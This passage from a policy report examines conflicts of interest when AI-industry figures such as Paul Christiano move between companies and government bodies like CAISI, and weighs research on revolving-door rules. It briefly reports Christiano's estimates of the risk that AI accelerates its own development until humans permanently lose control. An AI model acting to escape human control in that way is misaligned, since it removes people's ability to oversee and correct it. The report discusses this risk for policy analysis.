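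In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he thinks AI could soon speed up its own development so much that people permanently lose control of it. His subjective estimate of the risk of such a catastrophe is 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk acceptable, and he joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce it considerably. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked outsiders to judge every developer by results they can verify.

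Someone trying to please a company wouldn't say that, although he already had the seat by then. OpenAI may still gain credibility from having a well-known critic on its board. Financial News reported suspicions that AI companies recruit such people to influence regulation. It listed other examples, including the British investor Matt Clifford, who had just stepped down as chair of a government research agency to join Anthropic.

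The public evidence can't show whether Christiano's ties affected CAISI's work before September. Nobody has published a comparison of how CAISI treated OpenAI's models and those of other companies while he advised it. According to Financial News, he also had ties to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, having belonged to the body that oversees it until he entered government in 2024.

### Whether industry alumni should return to government

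The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep former Biden officials who joined AI companies out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. It argues that the companies want light regulation and large contracts, while most Americans want strong rules, and that appointees from the industry would bring its priorities into government. The group also objects to nonprofits close to the industry, such as RAISE US, a worker-retraining organisation that works with OpenAI and Anthropic and that Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, co-leads.

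Most of the group's evidence concerns the companies' lobbying and political donations, and the group doesn't identify any returning official who made a biased decision. The study of SEC accountants supports the group's argument better, since those staff favoured their old firms' clients without any financial reason. The patent study raises another concern, because an official who has moved to industry once may expect to go back.

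One argument against excluding people with industry ties is that few people outside the frontier companies have trained or tested the most capable models. A government that refuses to hire from those companies must either rely on what they tell it or train its own experts, which takes years. A blanket ban would have kept Christiano out of the AI Safety Institute. The administration's decision to drop Collin Burns, apparently over his work at Anthropic, shows how the government can lose a qualified candidate this way.

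Seru, who found that bank regulators left more often when enforcement was intense, told PBS that closing the revolving door would be devastating for agencies that already struggle to keep staff. Some evidence suggests that restrictions discourage people from serving. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer new candidates ran for American state legislatures after states limited what legislators could do once they left office. Moderates and independents were the most likely to stay away.

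Kalmenovitz and colleagues modeled the trade-off between leniency and recruitment for federal staff. They estimated that extending the one-year ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%, while abolishing it would raise leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. These effects are small, partly because officials can keep their salaries below the threshold that triggers the ban. The estimates are only a rough guide to the Revolving Door Project's proposal, because the model covers limits on leaving government and the proposal concerns returning to it.

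One option between a ban and no limits is for agencies to hire people from industry but require them to sell their shares and keep them away from their old employer's business for some years. In McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, Kubic suggests that the SEC should extend its current one-year wait before staff can review work connected with a former firm. Toynbee replies that an agency with few reviewers may not be able to spare them.

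That shortage would affect CAISI more. If it kept a former OpenAI engineer away from OpenAI's models, it would lose their help with one of the few companies whose models most need testing. If the engineer also had to stay away from competitors' models, as Christiano has agreed to do, they could advise on methods and standards but not on any particular model. The Revolving Door Project's narrower demand, about senior posts in AI policy and procurement, is easier to meet because a president can fill those posts from universities, think tanks and other agencies as well as companies.
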